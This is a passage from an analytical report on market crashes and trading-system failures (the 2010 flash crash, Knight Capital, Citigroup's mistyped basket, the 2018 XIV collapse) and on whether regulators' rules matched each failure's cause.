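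Menkveld and Bart Yueshen then studied the connections between markets. Suppose each of 12 exchanges has buyers for 1,000 shares near the current price. Someone who sells 5,000 shares on one exchange can normally reach buyers on the others, because arbitrageurs buy the shares on that exchange and resell them elsewhere. If the arbitrageurs stop, the seller runs out of buyers near that price after 1,000 shares.

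Menkveld (2017), in *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash*, describes how he and Yueshen tested for this. They measured how far prices for the same thing differed between venues and used a standard statistical method to flag abnormally large gaps. Gaps opened between the E-mini and SPY seconds before the crash, and also between venues for the 31 large-company shares that fell hardest. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen adds that the shares whose prices diverged between venues first were the first to crash. On this account the big seller was a victim. At the widest gap, E-mini contracts were offered for over 1% less than buyers were bidding for SPY, and the two researchers estimate that the seller lost between $98.6 million and $229.8 million by selling at such prices.

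This seems to contradict the official report, in which arbitrage worked well enough to carry the selling from futures to shares. Both can be true if arbitrage worked until about 2:44 p.m. and then failed. The report says that in the last seconds arbitrageurs were perhaps "unable or unwilling" to buy enough. It is harder to tell whether prices fell because the arbitrageurs had stopped, or the arbitrageurs stopped because prices were falling too fast. A few seconds' difference in timing is weak evidence for either, and Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive" in their published paper. Yueshen still writes that the true cause of the crash is not understood.

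CFA Institute's *Exchange Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash* summarizes a separate study of exchange-traded funds, which also found that the spread of trading across many venues helps explain the extreme price moves. The study concerns which securities fell furthest, so it is compatible with any account of what started the selling.

### The Sarao case

In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, US authorities charged a new suspect, Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-mini contracts from his parents' house in Hounslow. Prosecutors accused him of spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders that one intends to cancel. A spoofer who wants to buy cheaply places large sell orders slightly above the market price. Other traders' programs treat these as a sign that the price will soon fall and lower their own prices. The spoofer then buys from them and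 cancels the sell orders.

Prosecutors said that Sarao's program contributed to the crash. They said it ran for more than two hours on 6 May and that at times its orders made up more than a fifth of all sell orders waiting in the E-mini book. But according to the authorities' own timeline, he switched the program off at about 2:40 p.m., just before the steepest part of the fall.

Lange, Lenglet and Seyfert (2016) report in *Cultures of High-frequency Trading* that some researchers saw no evidence that Sarao had caused the crash and thought the authorities had confused correlation with causation. Others doubted that any one person could have such an effect on so complex a market. The article raises the question of whether Sarao was a villain or someone whose small actions happened to set off the crash.

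The courts never decided whether Sarao's orders helped cause the crash, because his guilty plea meant there was no trial. He pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing, which establishes that he misled other traders, and he agreed to give up about $12.9 million. In January 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to the four months he had already spent in a British prison and a year of home confinement.

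Kirilenko and colleagues had, unsurprisingly, not found him, because they worked from completed trades, and a fake order that its owner cancels in time never becomes a trade. Several of the rival accounts differ partly because the data available to each researcher covered only part of the chain of events.

### What each account would have regulators do

The table gives the link each account stresses, the rule that would follow from it and what US authorities did. Some accounts explicitly recommend their rule. For the Sarao charges, Nanex and the official report's criticism of the selling program, the table gives the rule that the explanation implies.

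| Account | Link it stresses | Rule it favors | What US authorities adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official report | A selling program that took no account of price | Price or time limits in such programs; trading pauses | Pauses, but no specific limits on such programs |
| Kirilenko and colleagues | Fast traders who take the last bids | Short pauses, then a coordinated reopening | Pauses |
| Nanex | Bursts of reselling | Limits on such bursts | None |
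| CME Group | Share exchanges with differing rules | Common price limits and pauses; no stub quotes; fixed standards for cancelling trades | All four, in some form |
| Easley and co-authors | One-sided trading that drives market makers away | A contract to insure market makers | None |
| Menkveld and Yueshen | Failed arbitrage between venues | Live tracking of price gaps | None |
| Sarao prosecutors | Fake orders | A ban on spoofing | A ban, in July 2010 |

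CME Group got nearly everything it asked for, but this is weak evidence of its influence, because it was largely endorsing rules already approved or proposed for markets run by others. The SEC had approved the new standards for cancelling trades three weeks before CME made its statement, and the exchanges had already filed the stub-quote ban.

The oddest entry is the ban on spoofing, which Congress put into the Dodd-Frank Act almost five years before anyone charged Sarao. The ban's date and text don't show whether it addressed a cause of the crash. If his orders did contribute, lawmakers had banned part of the cause without knowing it. If they didn't, the ban is a sensible rule against cheating that has nothing to do with the crash.

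### Bug, predator or fraud?

The sociologist Robert Seyfert doubts that better data would end disagreements of this kind. In *Bugs, Predations or Manipulations?* (2016), he argues that groups in the market have incompatible ways of interpreting strange trading patterns. Engineers who build trading systems see a burst of senseless orders and look for a bug. Traders on the other side of those orders see a predator, while regulators see possible manipulation and look for intent to deceive. Each group asks different questions of the same data and accepts different kinds of answer.

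If this is right, "the cause" that a rule should follow depends on who is describing it. A bug calls for testing, predatory trading calls for limits on what fast traders may do, and manipulation calls for an investigation. Lange and colleagues, including Seyfert, add that people's opinions on high-frequency trading tend to depend on their position in the market. They don't expect these differences to disappear once everyone understands the technology.

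The flash crash fits Seyfert's argument fairly well. The exchange found that its market had worked properly, and the seller found that its sale had been harmless. Themis Trading, a broker and long-standing critic of high-frequency trading, read Menkveld's "agent interaction" as a reference to high-frequency traders. The argument explains why people prefer certain causes, but it doesn't make all the causes equally likely. Some of the disagreements were about checkable facts, such as whether the selling program slowed down when prices fell. The seller's own records bear directly on that question and changed what a careful person should believe about the program.

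Several links in the causal chain are also undisputed. Bids in the E-mini had almost vanished by 2:45 p.m., and prices began to recover after a five-second pause. Market orders in some shares executed against one-cent stub quotes because no real bids were left. CME Group rejected the case against the seller but still wanted stub quotes abolished. A ban on stub quotes was right whether the selling began with a mutual fund, a spoofer or bad news from Greece.

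The dispute therefore does little to weaken the claim that the stub-quote ban and the price bands addressed a real problem, since both act on the final part of the chain of events, which is undisputed. It does far more to weaken any claim that regulators found *the* cause and fixed it. The accounts disagree mainly about whose behavior should have been different before 2:45 p.m., and regulators adopted very little to address that behavior, perhaps partly because of the disagreement. Limits on selling programs would have burdened mutual funds, limits on rapid reselling would have burdened high-frequency traders, and each group could cite serious research as evidence that the other was to blame.

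## Did Knight Capital's known fault get a matching rule?

The cause of Knight Capital's failure on 1 August 2012 is not in dispute, which makes it possible to check whether a rule addressed it. While installing new software, a technician missed one computer, and old code on that computer kept sending orders after customers had received all their shares. The main account is the SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, but its chief executive, Thomas Joyce, had already blamed a software bug that activated "dormant" code, according to Financial Planning's *Schapiro*.

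### One server out of eight

Knight handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its main systems, a router called SMARS, split each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent these to exchanges. The New York Stock Exchange was to open a new program for small investors' orders on 1 August, four weeks after the SEC approved it. Knight wrote new code for SMARS so that its customers could take part.

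The new code was meant to replace a routine called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had never deleted. Knight reused Power Peg's flag for the new code. The flag was a yes-or-no marker that determined which routine the router ran. Setting it to "yes" would start the new code on an updated server, but would still start Power Peg on a server without the update.

By then Power Peg was no longer safe to run. Suppose a customer wants 500 shares and the router buys them 100 at a time. A counter adds up the purchases and stops the router after the fifth. In 2005 Knight moved this counter to an earlier point in the router's code so that another application could use it, but did not retest Power Peg. After the move, Power Peg could no longer detect when an order was complete, so it would keep buying 100 shares at a time until someone switched it off.

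Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, a few of SMARS's eight servers at a time. A technician did not copy it to one server. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the omission.

From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August until the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent 97 emails to a group of Knight staff. The emails referred to SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alarms, and staff generally did not read them.

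After the market opened, seven servers worked correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg. Knight's technology staff looked for the fault while the system was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven working servers, presumably because they suspected the newest software. This made the problem much worse, because new orders then started Power Peg on those servers too. Knight had given its staff no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

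Within about 45 minutes, Knight had turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, an average of almost 1.9 million shares per order. It had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading. Knight lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions.

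### The checks that were missing

The SEC concluded that "a simple double-check" of the installation could have averted the event. A procedure for acting on the emails could also have averted it, and a retest of Power Peg in 2005 could have revealed the broken counter. These precautions address the particular mistakes Knight made. Two other controls would have worked regardless of what went wrong inside the router.

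One check was to compare the orders leaving SMARS with the orders entering it. If a router receives an order for 500 shares and buys 5,000, it is broken, and a program can detect this without identifying the cause. Another part of Knight's order system had detected that the customers' orders were filled, but it did not pass this information to SMARS.

The other was to enforce a limit that Knight had already set. Its systems could not match the surplus trades to any unfilled customer order, so they put the trades in a holding account called the 33 Account, which had a limit of $2 million. Nothing stopped the router when the account exceeded that limit. The unwanted positions came to about $6.65 billion. If they had built up at an even pace, the account would have passed its limit in the first second.

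Senior staff saw the account filling up when the market opened. But their monitoring tool did not display the limits, raised no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. Knight knew how to build an automatic stop, because one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down when their losses reached a set level.

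Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data from a weekend disaster drill after real trading began on Monday. The mistake cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added an item to a checklist. The SEC criticized Knight for making only changes "designed to prevent the exact problem at hand from recurring".

Rule-makers can also fit a rule too closely to one failure. A rule that matched the Knight failure exactly would require brokers to delete unused code and never reuse a flag, but it would do nothing about a different bug in another router. A limit on a firm's total exposure matches the cause less closely but is a much better safeguard.

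### Software error or runaway machines?

Knight announced on 2 August that newly installed trading software was responsible, so reporters had the outline of the cause within a day. After the flash crash of May 2010, they had spent days guessing. Many reports then treated Knight's error as a symptom of high-speed trading. Popper (2012), in *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million*, reported the company's explanation in The New York Times and in the next sentence tied the event to the "potentially destabilizing effect" of computerized trading.

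Early press reports got some details wrong. Fortune's *Why Knight lost $440 million in 45 minutes* (2012) correctly suggested that Knight had bungled an upgrade, but wrongly suggested that the orders were not real and that Knight would have traded harmlessly with itself if other firms' computers had not traded with it. The Register's *How one bad algorithm cost traders $440m* (2012) blamed a faulty test of the new software. Both were still much closer to the SEC's eventual account than the fat-finger story had been to the official account of the flash crash.

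A few articles focused on how the firm had managed its software. Cendrowski (2012), in *Why Knight won't be the only one*, asked why such a prominent firm had put faulty code into the market. In The New York Times' *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No 'Off' Switch* (2012), a high-speed trading specialist said every firm where he had worked had an automatic kill switch. The lack of a switch was part of the technical cause, although the headline puts the blame on the machine.

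Other coverage focused on the runaway machine. The Japan Times' *When speed kills* (2012) described "an algorithm run amok" and questioned the benefits of such programs. The Daily Beast's *How Wall Street Computers Almost Killed Knight Trading* presented Knight and the flash crash as part of a trend. Partridge, in *The reign of the machines*, correctly attributed the loss to a coding error and then asked whether it was time to curb high-frequency trading. According to Associated Press' *Cost of glitch for Knight Capital* (2012), Joyce went on television to defend high-speed trading, which suggests that he thought it was under attack.

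So the public story identified the trigger correctly but drew a lesson that did not follow from it. Politicians and campaigners drew the same lesson. Opening remarks at a Senate hearing on 20 September listed Knight with the flash crash and two botched share launches as "dangers and costs of fast-moving computer-driven trading" (U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 112-748*). The pressure group Better Markets complained of "high speed computer trading mayhem" in *High Frequency Computer Trading* (2012).

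SEC head Schapiro publicly rejected this reading on 2 October. In *Introductory Remarks at SEC's Market Technology Roundtable*, she called Knight's failure one of several "basic technology 101 issues". She pointed out that the trading data did not show the rapid placing and cancelling of orders that people associate with high-frequency traders. The trouble was that Knight's orders had gone through, so a levy on cancelled orders like the French one would hardly have affected them. Schapiro also said she worried that the debate about high-frequency trading and market structure would overshadow the duller subject of reliable systems.

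Speed still mattered. A person filling orders by hand could have made the same mistake and lost very little before a colleague intervened. Schapiro acknowledged that competition to launch products quickly may leave less time for testing, and four weeks from approval to launch is not long. Both points support requiring testing and automatic limits at any firm that trades by computer, whatever its strategy.

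### The rule Knight had already broken

The SEC drafted the market access rule before the flash crash, and the rule had applied to Knight since July 2011, with some parts taking effect that November. It required brokers to automatically block duplicate orders and orders that would take them past their capital limits. If Knight had complied, these blocks would have stopped the router very early in the 45 minutes.

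Knight's compliance staff had thought the firm complied with the rule. Before it took effect, they listed the firm's existing controls, confirmed that each one worked and concluded that this was enough. They did not ask what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In March 2012 Joyce signed the annual certificate the rule requires, but through a drafting error it stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply. A duty to have reasonable controls achieves little if the firm decides for itself what is reasonable and nobody checks until after a disaster.

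In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay $12 million, less than 3% of what it had lost, and to hire an independent consultant to review how it wrote, installed and controlled its software. The SEC described the case as its first enforcement action under Rule 15c3-5. Exchanges had already brought at least two smaller cases, according to the law firm WilmerHale's alert *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*. Schapiro had said a year earlier that the loss itself was the industry's wake-up call.

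The settlement also broadened what brokers understood the rule to mean. WilmerHale noted that the SEC had not issued formal guidance on it. The SEC faulted Knight for having no second technician review the installation, not retesting old code and lacking a procedure to halt a router that was behaving strangely. The rule does not specifically mention any of these measures. WilmerHale thought they resembled the duties in a regulation the SEC had proposed for exchanges, and advised other brokers to study the order. In practice, the settlement gave brokers something like new guidance, but it formally bound only Knight, and no court tested the SEC's reading of the rule.

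This is good evidence that officials respond to the technical cause, with the large qualification that they had written the rule before the event. Press coverage of the settlement was also closer to the cause. In *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine*, Pfeifer wrote about a software glitch and missing safeguards and did not mention high-frequency trading.

Two rules adopted after the flash crash had also helped. Circuit breakers paused trading in some of the shares that Knight's orders had moved, and exchanges used the standards for cancelling trades to decide which trades could stand, according to a statement by Schapiro in CMS's *SEC* (2012). The standards protected other traders' deals and left Knight with most of the cost. Asked later whether the SEC would change the standards, Schapiro said there was nothing "concrete planned".

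### What officials considered next

The table puts the four questions to the market access rule and to the three measures that came up afterwards.

| Measure | First proposed | What it acts on | Likely effect on the Knight failure | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market access rule | January 2010 | Duplicate orders; orders beyond capital limits | Would have stopped it early, if Knight had complied | Errors and excessive risk in automated trading |
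| Exchange kill switches | By September 2012 | Any firm whose trading passes a set limit | A smaller loss, depending on the limit | Runaway errors at one firm |
| Regulation SCI | March 2013, building on policies from 1989 and 1991 | Systems of exchanges and other central institutions | Little or none | Reliance on complex technology; recent failures at trading venues |
| Extension of Regulation SCI | March 2023 | Systems of certain large brokers, among others | Possibly prevention, through reviews and reporting | Changes in markets and technology since 2014 |

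None of the four restricts high-frequency trading as such. The public story helped create pressure for action, but it is hard to find in what officials proposed.

A kill switch, as the SEC uses the term, lets an exchange set limits on a firm's trading and refuse its orders once the firm exceeds them. Kill switches had broad support even before the October roundtable. Markets Media reported that by late September the four largest US stock exchanges had said they were ready to set them up. An industry working group recommended them in a letter to the SEC on 28 September, according to Markets Media's *SEC Addresses Market Technology*.

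The disagreements were about how to design the kill switches. Lou Steinberg of the broker TD Ameritrade warned that automatic switches "carry more potential harm than manual ones", because they can malfunction like any other software (The Regulatory Review, *Discussion of Securities Market "Kill Switch" Dominates SEC Roundtable*, 2012). According to SIFMA's *SEC Roundtable on Market Technology*, Schapiro asked whether a "blunter but simpler" tool might be better, and panelists replied that they wanted several layers of thresholds and a chance to explain themselves before anyone cut them off.

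These worries were reasonable. Knight handled a tenth of the market, so an exchange would have had to give it a very high limit, and much damage could have occurred before the switch tripped. A switch that wrongly cut off a large market maker on an afternoon like 6 May 2010 would have removed bids just when the market was running out of them. The control missing at Knight was a $2 million limit on one account, which an exchange could not have enforced because it sees only the orders that reach it and cannot tell which ones the firm's customers really placed.

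The SEC did not write a kill-switch rule after the roundtable. According to *Kill switches*, a blog post by the software vendor NICE Actimize, the SEC returned to the idea and asked exchanges to create switches after a central system for price data broke down. The SEC's summary of the duties in Regulation SCI, its next large rule on market technology, does not include a kill switch.

### A new rule for the exchanges

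The history and scope of Regulation SCI (Systems Compliance and Integrity) suggest that it is not the rule that matches Knight's fault, even though the SEC proposed it seven months after the failure. The regulation requires exchanges and other central institutions to keep their systems reliable, review them every year, correct failures and report them to the SEC.

The SEC issued its first policy on exchanges' computer systems in 1989, after the October 1987 crash overloaded them. Compliance was voluntary. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended making it mandatory. By August 2012 the SEC was already working on a rule for exchanges and similar venues, and Schapiro responded to Knight's loss by speeding it up, according to *How the Knight Algo-Glitch Might Impact You* (2012). The SEC published the proposal as *Regulation Systems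 Compliance and Integrity* (2013). Its section on recent events covers the flash crash, a hacking attack on Nasdaq and the two failed share launches of 2012, while a footnote describes Knight's loss.

This fits the view that incidents release rules already in preparation. It also shows the drawback of making rules that way, because the available draft was written for exchanges and Knight was a broker. The SEC asked the public whether to include brokers, but the regulation it adopted in November 2014 covers only those that run large alternative trading systems. It applied to about 44 institutions, and the law firm Milbank's *SEC Adopts Regulation SCI to Strengthen Controls for Technological Systems* says the SEC "notably declined" to extend it to brokers in general. Other brokers are affected mainly when an exchange requires them to take part in its disaster-recovery tests.

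Brokers were already subject to the market access rule, which was a reasonable defense for leaving them out of Regulation SCI. But Regulation SCI contains duties that the older rule lacks, and the duty to report serious system failures to the SEC might have mattered. Under that duty, Knight would probably have had to report an episode like its $7.5 million loss in October 2011. Officials would then have had nearly ten months to ask what else could send out mistaken orders.

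The SEC's leaders knew the rule excluded brokers. At the meeting where the SEC adopted it, commissioners Luis Aguilar and Kara Stein raised the exclusion and said more work was needed, according to SIFMA's *SEC Open Meeting on Regulation SCI*. Mary Jo White, then the chair, told her staff to recommend whether brokers should have a similar framework (Gibson Dunn, 2014).

The SEC took more than eight years to propose extending Regulation SCI to brokers above certain thresholds for assets or trading activity, which it did in March 2023. The change would presumably have covered a firm like Knight in its day. On 12 June 2025, under new leadership, the SEC withdrew the proposal along with 13 others, including some on cybersecurity and climate-related disclosure. It said it would issue a new proposal if it decided to pursue any of them again, according to Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed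 Rules*. LexBlog's *SEC Formally Withdraws Various Proposed Rules* (2025) lists the Regulation SCI amendments among those withdrawn. Almost thirteen years after Knight's failure, the main US rule on the reliability of market systems still did not apply to most firms like it.

### Citigroup's mistyped basket

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London mistyped an order, the kind of error that had at first been wrongly blamed for the 2010 flash crash. The trader meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but entered 58 million in the field for the number of index units. At more than $7,600 a unit, this created a basket worth $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks.

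The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) traces the order through Citigroup's controls. A pop-up listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode every warning that could be overridden. Blocks that traders could not override stopped $248 billion of the basket, and further checks stopped $7 billion. The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm designed to sell it gradually over the day, and other controls then suspended orders worth $163 billion. Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader noticed and cancelled the rest, 14 minutes after placing the order. An index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

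The obvious missing control was a block on the total value of a basket, which Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had had in place since May 2013. The people who should have caught the mistake did no better than Knight's. A desk covering for absent colleagues did not act on 284 alerts, and a second team emailed that desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

In May 2024 the FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises large financial firms, fined it another £33.9 million. The PRA noted in its *Final Notice* (2024) that it had repeatedly criticized the firm's trading controls since 2018. Citigroup had fixed most of the problems identified in that period, but not the one that mattered most on the day of the incident.

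Like Knight, Citigroup broke rules that were already in force, in its case UK rules on algorithmic trading that came from MiFID II. The PRA had never enforced its version before, according to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised the PRA. As at Knight, the regulators used the case to explain what they expected. The law firm Linklaters found "key new guidance" in the two notices, including lessons about the design of warning screens (Linklaters' *The Citi fat finger fines ... and UI design*).

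But Citigroup's controls stopped about 94% of the mistaken basket, and the trader cancelled most of the rest before it sold. Knight's controls did almost nothing, and Citigroup lost about a tenth as much as Knight. One comparison cannot show that the rules caused the difference, since the two errors were different in kind and Citigroup's algorithm was built to sell slowly. Still, it suggests that several automatic limits are useful even when the most important one is missing.

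### Does a clear cause bring only enforcement?

There are good reasons to expect a clear cause to lead to an enforcement case rather than a new rule. Regulators need a particular firm and a particular breach to bring a case, and a clear cause helps them identify both. It also lets officials say that the rule was sound and the firm was at fault, which is easier than writing a new rule and less embarrassing than admitting to a gap. Officials had no such culprit for the flash crash, at least until Sarao was charged five years later.

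However, other faults with equally clear causes did lead to new rules. In March 2012 the exchange BATS abandoned the launch of its own shares because a flaw in new code sent part of its matching engine into an endless loop. Two months later, Nasdaq's software delayed the start of trading in Facebook because it recalculated the opening price every time someone cancelled an order, and people kept cancelling. Schapiro described both as basic errors like Knight's, and the SEC cited both in its proposal for Regulation SCI. Mizuho's mistyped order of 2005 also had an obvious cause, and was among the incidents behind the market access rule.

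Whether a binding rule already covered the fault seems to predict the regulator's response better than whether the cause was clear. The SEC fined Knight under a rule that already bound brokers in 2012, but it wrote Regulation SCI for exchanges because their systems were covered mainly by a voluntary program. A regulator can also enforce and write rules at the same time. The SEC brought a case against Nasdaq over its systems in May 2013, while Regulation SCI was out for comment. But a regulator that already has a broad rule can stretch it to fit a new failure, as the SEC did with Knight, and then has much less reason to write another.

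## What followed when algorithms were blamed for the 2018 volatility spike

The SEC could fine Knight Capital under an existing rule after its failure, but the volatility spike of 5 February 2018 had no obvious offender. Within a day, traders, newspapers and the Treasury Secretary had blamed trading algorithms. No rule on algorithms followed, which suggests that publicity and political backing are not enough to produce one. The main SEC rule that came afterwards concerns how funds use derivatives, which are contracts, such as futures, whose value depends on the price of something else. The SEC had first proposed it in 2015, and it does not cover XIV, the product that collapsed.

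### "Blame the machines"

The Dow fell 1,175 points that Monday, its largest point drop until then, and at one stage it lost 700 points in 20 minutes. A Washington Post article reprinted in the NZ Herald said traders and analysts had settled on "an increasingly routine explanation: Blame the machines". On Tuesday, Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin said that algorithmic trading "definitely had an impact". The Dow rose 567 points that day.

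In 2018 the press blamed computers first, whereas in 2010 it had blamed a typing error before turning to fast computers. Many of the analysts were already thinking of the 2010 flash crash. One investment manager told the Post that nobody could compete with a computer making 1,000 trades a second. Another said the machines had started the sell-off and small investors were now joining in.

The article also mentioned high share prices and nervous traders, and warned that nobody could yet know how much algorithms had contributed. Eric Hunsader of Nanex, who had blamed high-frequency traders for the flash crash, said that "the only way to know is with audit trail data" and complained that outsiders couldn't see any. The consolidated audit trail could not have settled the question, because brokers did not start reporting to it until 2020.

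By Tuesday the trade press was covering the collapse of XIV, an exchange-traded note designed as a bet on calm markets. *Inverse VIX ETN Shuts Down* (2018) reported that XIV, which had $1.9 billion in assets the previous Friday, had lost nearly all its value. The Post's article had told general readers about fast programs that sold shares, but it did not mention XIV or any product like it.

### Why opposite bets both led to buying

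Products like XIV are designed to return a fixed multiple of each day's change in an index of VIX futures, such as twice the change for a 2x product. XIV was an inverse, or −1x, product, so it gained 1% when the futures fell 1% and lost 1% when they rose 1%. Maizels calculated in *Is the tail wagging the dog?*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, that anyone who bet against volatility by holding inverse products from 2013 to 2017 would have ended up with about eight times the original investment.

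To offer the same multiple again the next day, the issuer has to adjust its futures position before the day ends. For example, a −1x product with $1 billion in assets starts the day with a $1 billion short position, which means it has sold futures and gains if their price falls. If the futures rise 30%, the product loses $300 million and has $700 million left. But its short position has grown to $1.3 billion, so the issuer must buy $600 million of futures to shrink it to $700 million.

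A 2x product with the same $1 billion in assets starts with $2 billion of futures. The 30% rise increases the value of its futures to $2.6 billion and its assets to $1.6 billion. To restore 2x exposure, the issuer needs $3.2 billion of futures, so it must also buy $600 million.

The general formula takes only a few steps. A product with assets *A* and multiple *L* starts with a position of *LA*. If the futures return *r*, the position becomes *LA*(1 + *r*) and the assets become *A*(1 + *Lr*). The position ought to be *L* times the new assets, or *LA*(1 + *Lr*). Subtracting the position the product has from the one it needs gives the amount to trade:

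*L*(*L* − 1)*rA*

*L*(*L* − 1) equals 2 when the leverage multiple *L* is either −1 or 2, so these two opposite bets require the same purchase. It equals zero for an ordinary 1x fund.

These purchases can push up the futures price, which then requires more purchases. In the example, each further percentage point rise in the futures adds $20 million to each product's purchases, or $40 million for the pair. The buying tapers off if $40 million of purchases raises the price by less than a point. If it raises the price by more than that, each round of buying is larger than the last, until the inverse product has no money left.

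Other traders could also work out what the issuers would need to buy. The BIS explained that the issuers calculated their products' values at 4:15 p.m. and traded just before then. Anyone who had watched volatility rise all day knew that the issuers would soon be buying, whether their products gained or lost value when volatility rose. Some began bidding up VIX futures at about 3:30, which increased the amount that the issuers would need. Market contacts told the Bank of England that issuers had to buy between 120,000 and 250,000 contracts, or 55 to 110% of a normal day's trading in the two nearest contracts. Traders exchanged 115,862 contracts in one minute at 4:08.

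The formula fits XIV's loss. By Maizels's figures, one-month VIX futures rose 96% that day, so a −1x product should have lost about 96%. XIV's net asset value fell 96.3%, from $115.55 to $4.22. The BIS's lower figure of 84% seems to describe the fall in the note's trading price. On assets of $1.9 billion, the formula gives purchases of about $3.6 billion, nearly twice the product's prior value. However, the buying itself caused part of the 96% rise.

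The danger came from several issuers having to make very large purchases in the same few minutes while everyone else knew about it. Speed had little to do with this, because the products' terms determined the trades and a person could have calculated and placed them by hand.

### The fall in shares came first

XIV's price shows two separate events that day. According to *XIV hedging rule helped protect Credit Suisse*, the note fell from $109 to $99 by the time the stock market closed, then to $15 in after-hours trading. The S&P 500's entire fall of about 4% happened before the 4:00 close, so the burst of buying at 4:08 cannot have caused it.

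The rebalancing mechanism therefore explains the late spike in VIX futures and the end of XIV much better than it explains the afternoon's fall in share prices. Maizels attributes the return of volatility to strong US wage growth figures and estimates that only about a quarter of the day's rise in the VIX came at the end of the day, when the issuers had to buy.

It is less clear whether the buying that began at 3:30 also pushed shares down. The BIS thought it did, because dealers who sold VIX futures to the issuers protected themselves by selling E-mini contracts, and peaks and troughs in VIX futures came slightly before those in the E-mini. The Bank of England's contacts doubted that such products normally affect the S&P 500, and Maizels noted that the products were worth about $2 billion after the spike, compared with $24 trillion for the index's shares.

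That comparison is weaker than it looks, because prices respond to how much people trade in a given minute, and the sale that the official report blamed for the flash crash was also tiny compared with the whole market. But the BIS's evidence on timing is weak too, because one price can move before another without causing it to move, as Schapiro had told Congress about the E-mini in 2010. The volatility products may well have made the last half hour worse for shares, but they are unlikely to explain the whole day.

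So the public story was partly right, because automatic trades did cause a violent price move. But those trades were purchases of volatility futures, while the story was about the stock market. The programs selling shares that afternoon were still suspected of playing a part, but little was known about them.

### Issuers acted before regulators

XIV ended under its own terms, which allowed its issuer to redeem the notes early if their value during any day fell to 20% or less of the previous day's closing value. Credit Suisse (2018) announced that this had happened and that it expected to end the notes on 21 February. Since mid-2016, the bank had required firms that wanted newly created notes to supply hedges in exchange. These hedges helped the bank avoid losses when the product collapsed, but they did not protect the noteholders.

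The issuer ProShares cut the multiples of two competing funds, as *Volatility ETFs Adjust Goals Post-Correction* (2018) reported. Its inverse fund went from −1x to −0.5x and its leveraged fund from 2x to 1.5x. The change took effect at the close of business on 27 February, 22 days after the spike, according to an exchange filing published by the SEC. It lowered *L*(*L* − 1) from 2 to 0.75 for both funds. After a 30% rise, each fund would have to buy $225 million of futures per $1 billion of assets, down from $600 million. The change matched a technical cause more closely than most of the official measures in earlier sections, and there is no sign that a regulator ordered it.

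The losses and the lower multiples also made the problem less urgent. By Maizels's estimate, the exposure of leveraged products to volatility had fallen by about three quarters since early February, so a rule begun that spring would have applied to a much smaller market.

Investors sued Credit Suisse over XIV, and in 2021 a federal appeals court in New York let part of their case go ahead.

The SEC's own case concerned a software feature at S&P Dow Jones Indices, which published the index of VIX futures that issuers used for such products. An undisclosed quality check called Auto Hold kept repeating the last index value when a new one looked abnormal. On 5 February the new values were abnormal but correct. In an order quoted by NYU Law, the SEC found that the index did not change at intervals between the 4:00 hour and 5:08 p.m., while the futures were moving sharply. The SEC (2021) called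 the published values stale, and S&P Dow Jones Indices (2021) agreed to pay $9 million. As with Knight, the SEC used existing law against an identifiable firm with an identifiable fault, but this fault affected what investors could see, and the futures would have spiked without it.

### A fund rule that missed the note

The table puts the four questions to the official measures that came closest to the spike in subject or timing.

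| Measure | First proposed | What it acts on | Likely effect on the 2018 spike | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study of algorithmic trading | Probably by December 2017 | Lack of agreed facts about algorithms | None | Benefits and risks of algorithmic trading |
| Rule 18f-4 | 2015 | Leverage in registered funds | None on XIV | Outdated and inconsistent rules on derivatives |
| Sales rule, later dropped | November 2019 | Small investors who buy products they don't understand | Little; it apparently left out notes | Unexpected losses for long-term holders |
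| Conditions for new VIX funds | 2020 | Rebalancing crowded into a few minutes | A smaller spike, if every issuer had met them | Market impact of rebalancing |

The SEC (2020) adopted Rule 18f-4 on 28 October 2020, requiring funds that use derivatives heavily to have a program for managing the risks. The rule also generally limits these funds' value at risk, an estimate of how much a fund could lose in all but the worst cases, to 200% of the figure for a comparable portfolio without derivatives. In practice, new funds can't aim for more than twice an index's daily change in either direction.

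The rule is a poor fit as an SEC response to XIV, though the dates might suggest it was one. It covers registered funds, and XIV was a note, which is legally a debt of the issuing bank. Even if the rule had covered notes, a −1x product would have been well within the limit. The limit also allows −2x funds, for which *L*(*L* − 1) is 6, compared with 2 for XIV, so such a fund would have to buy three times as much as XIV for each dollar of assets.

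The SEC proposed a version of the rule in 2015, when XIV was still making money for its holders. The new version it proposed on 25 November 2019 added a rule on sales practices, according to the law firm Chapman. Brokers and investment advisers would have had to check that small investors were suited to leveraged and inverse products before letting them trade. Only this part of the package could plausibly have been a response to the losses in XIV.

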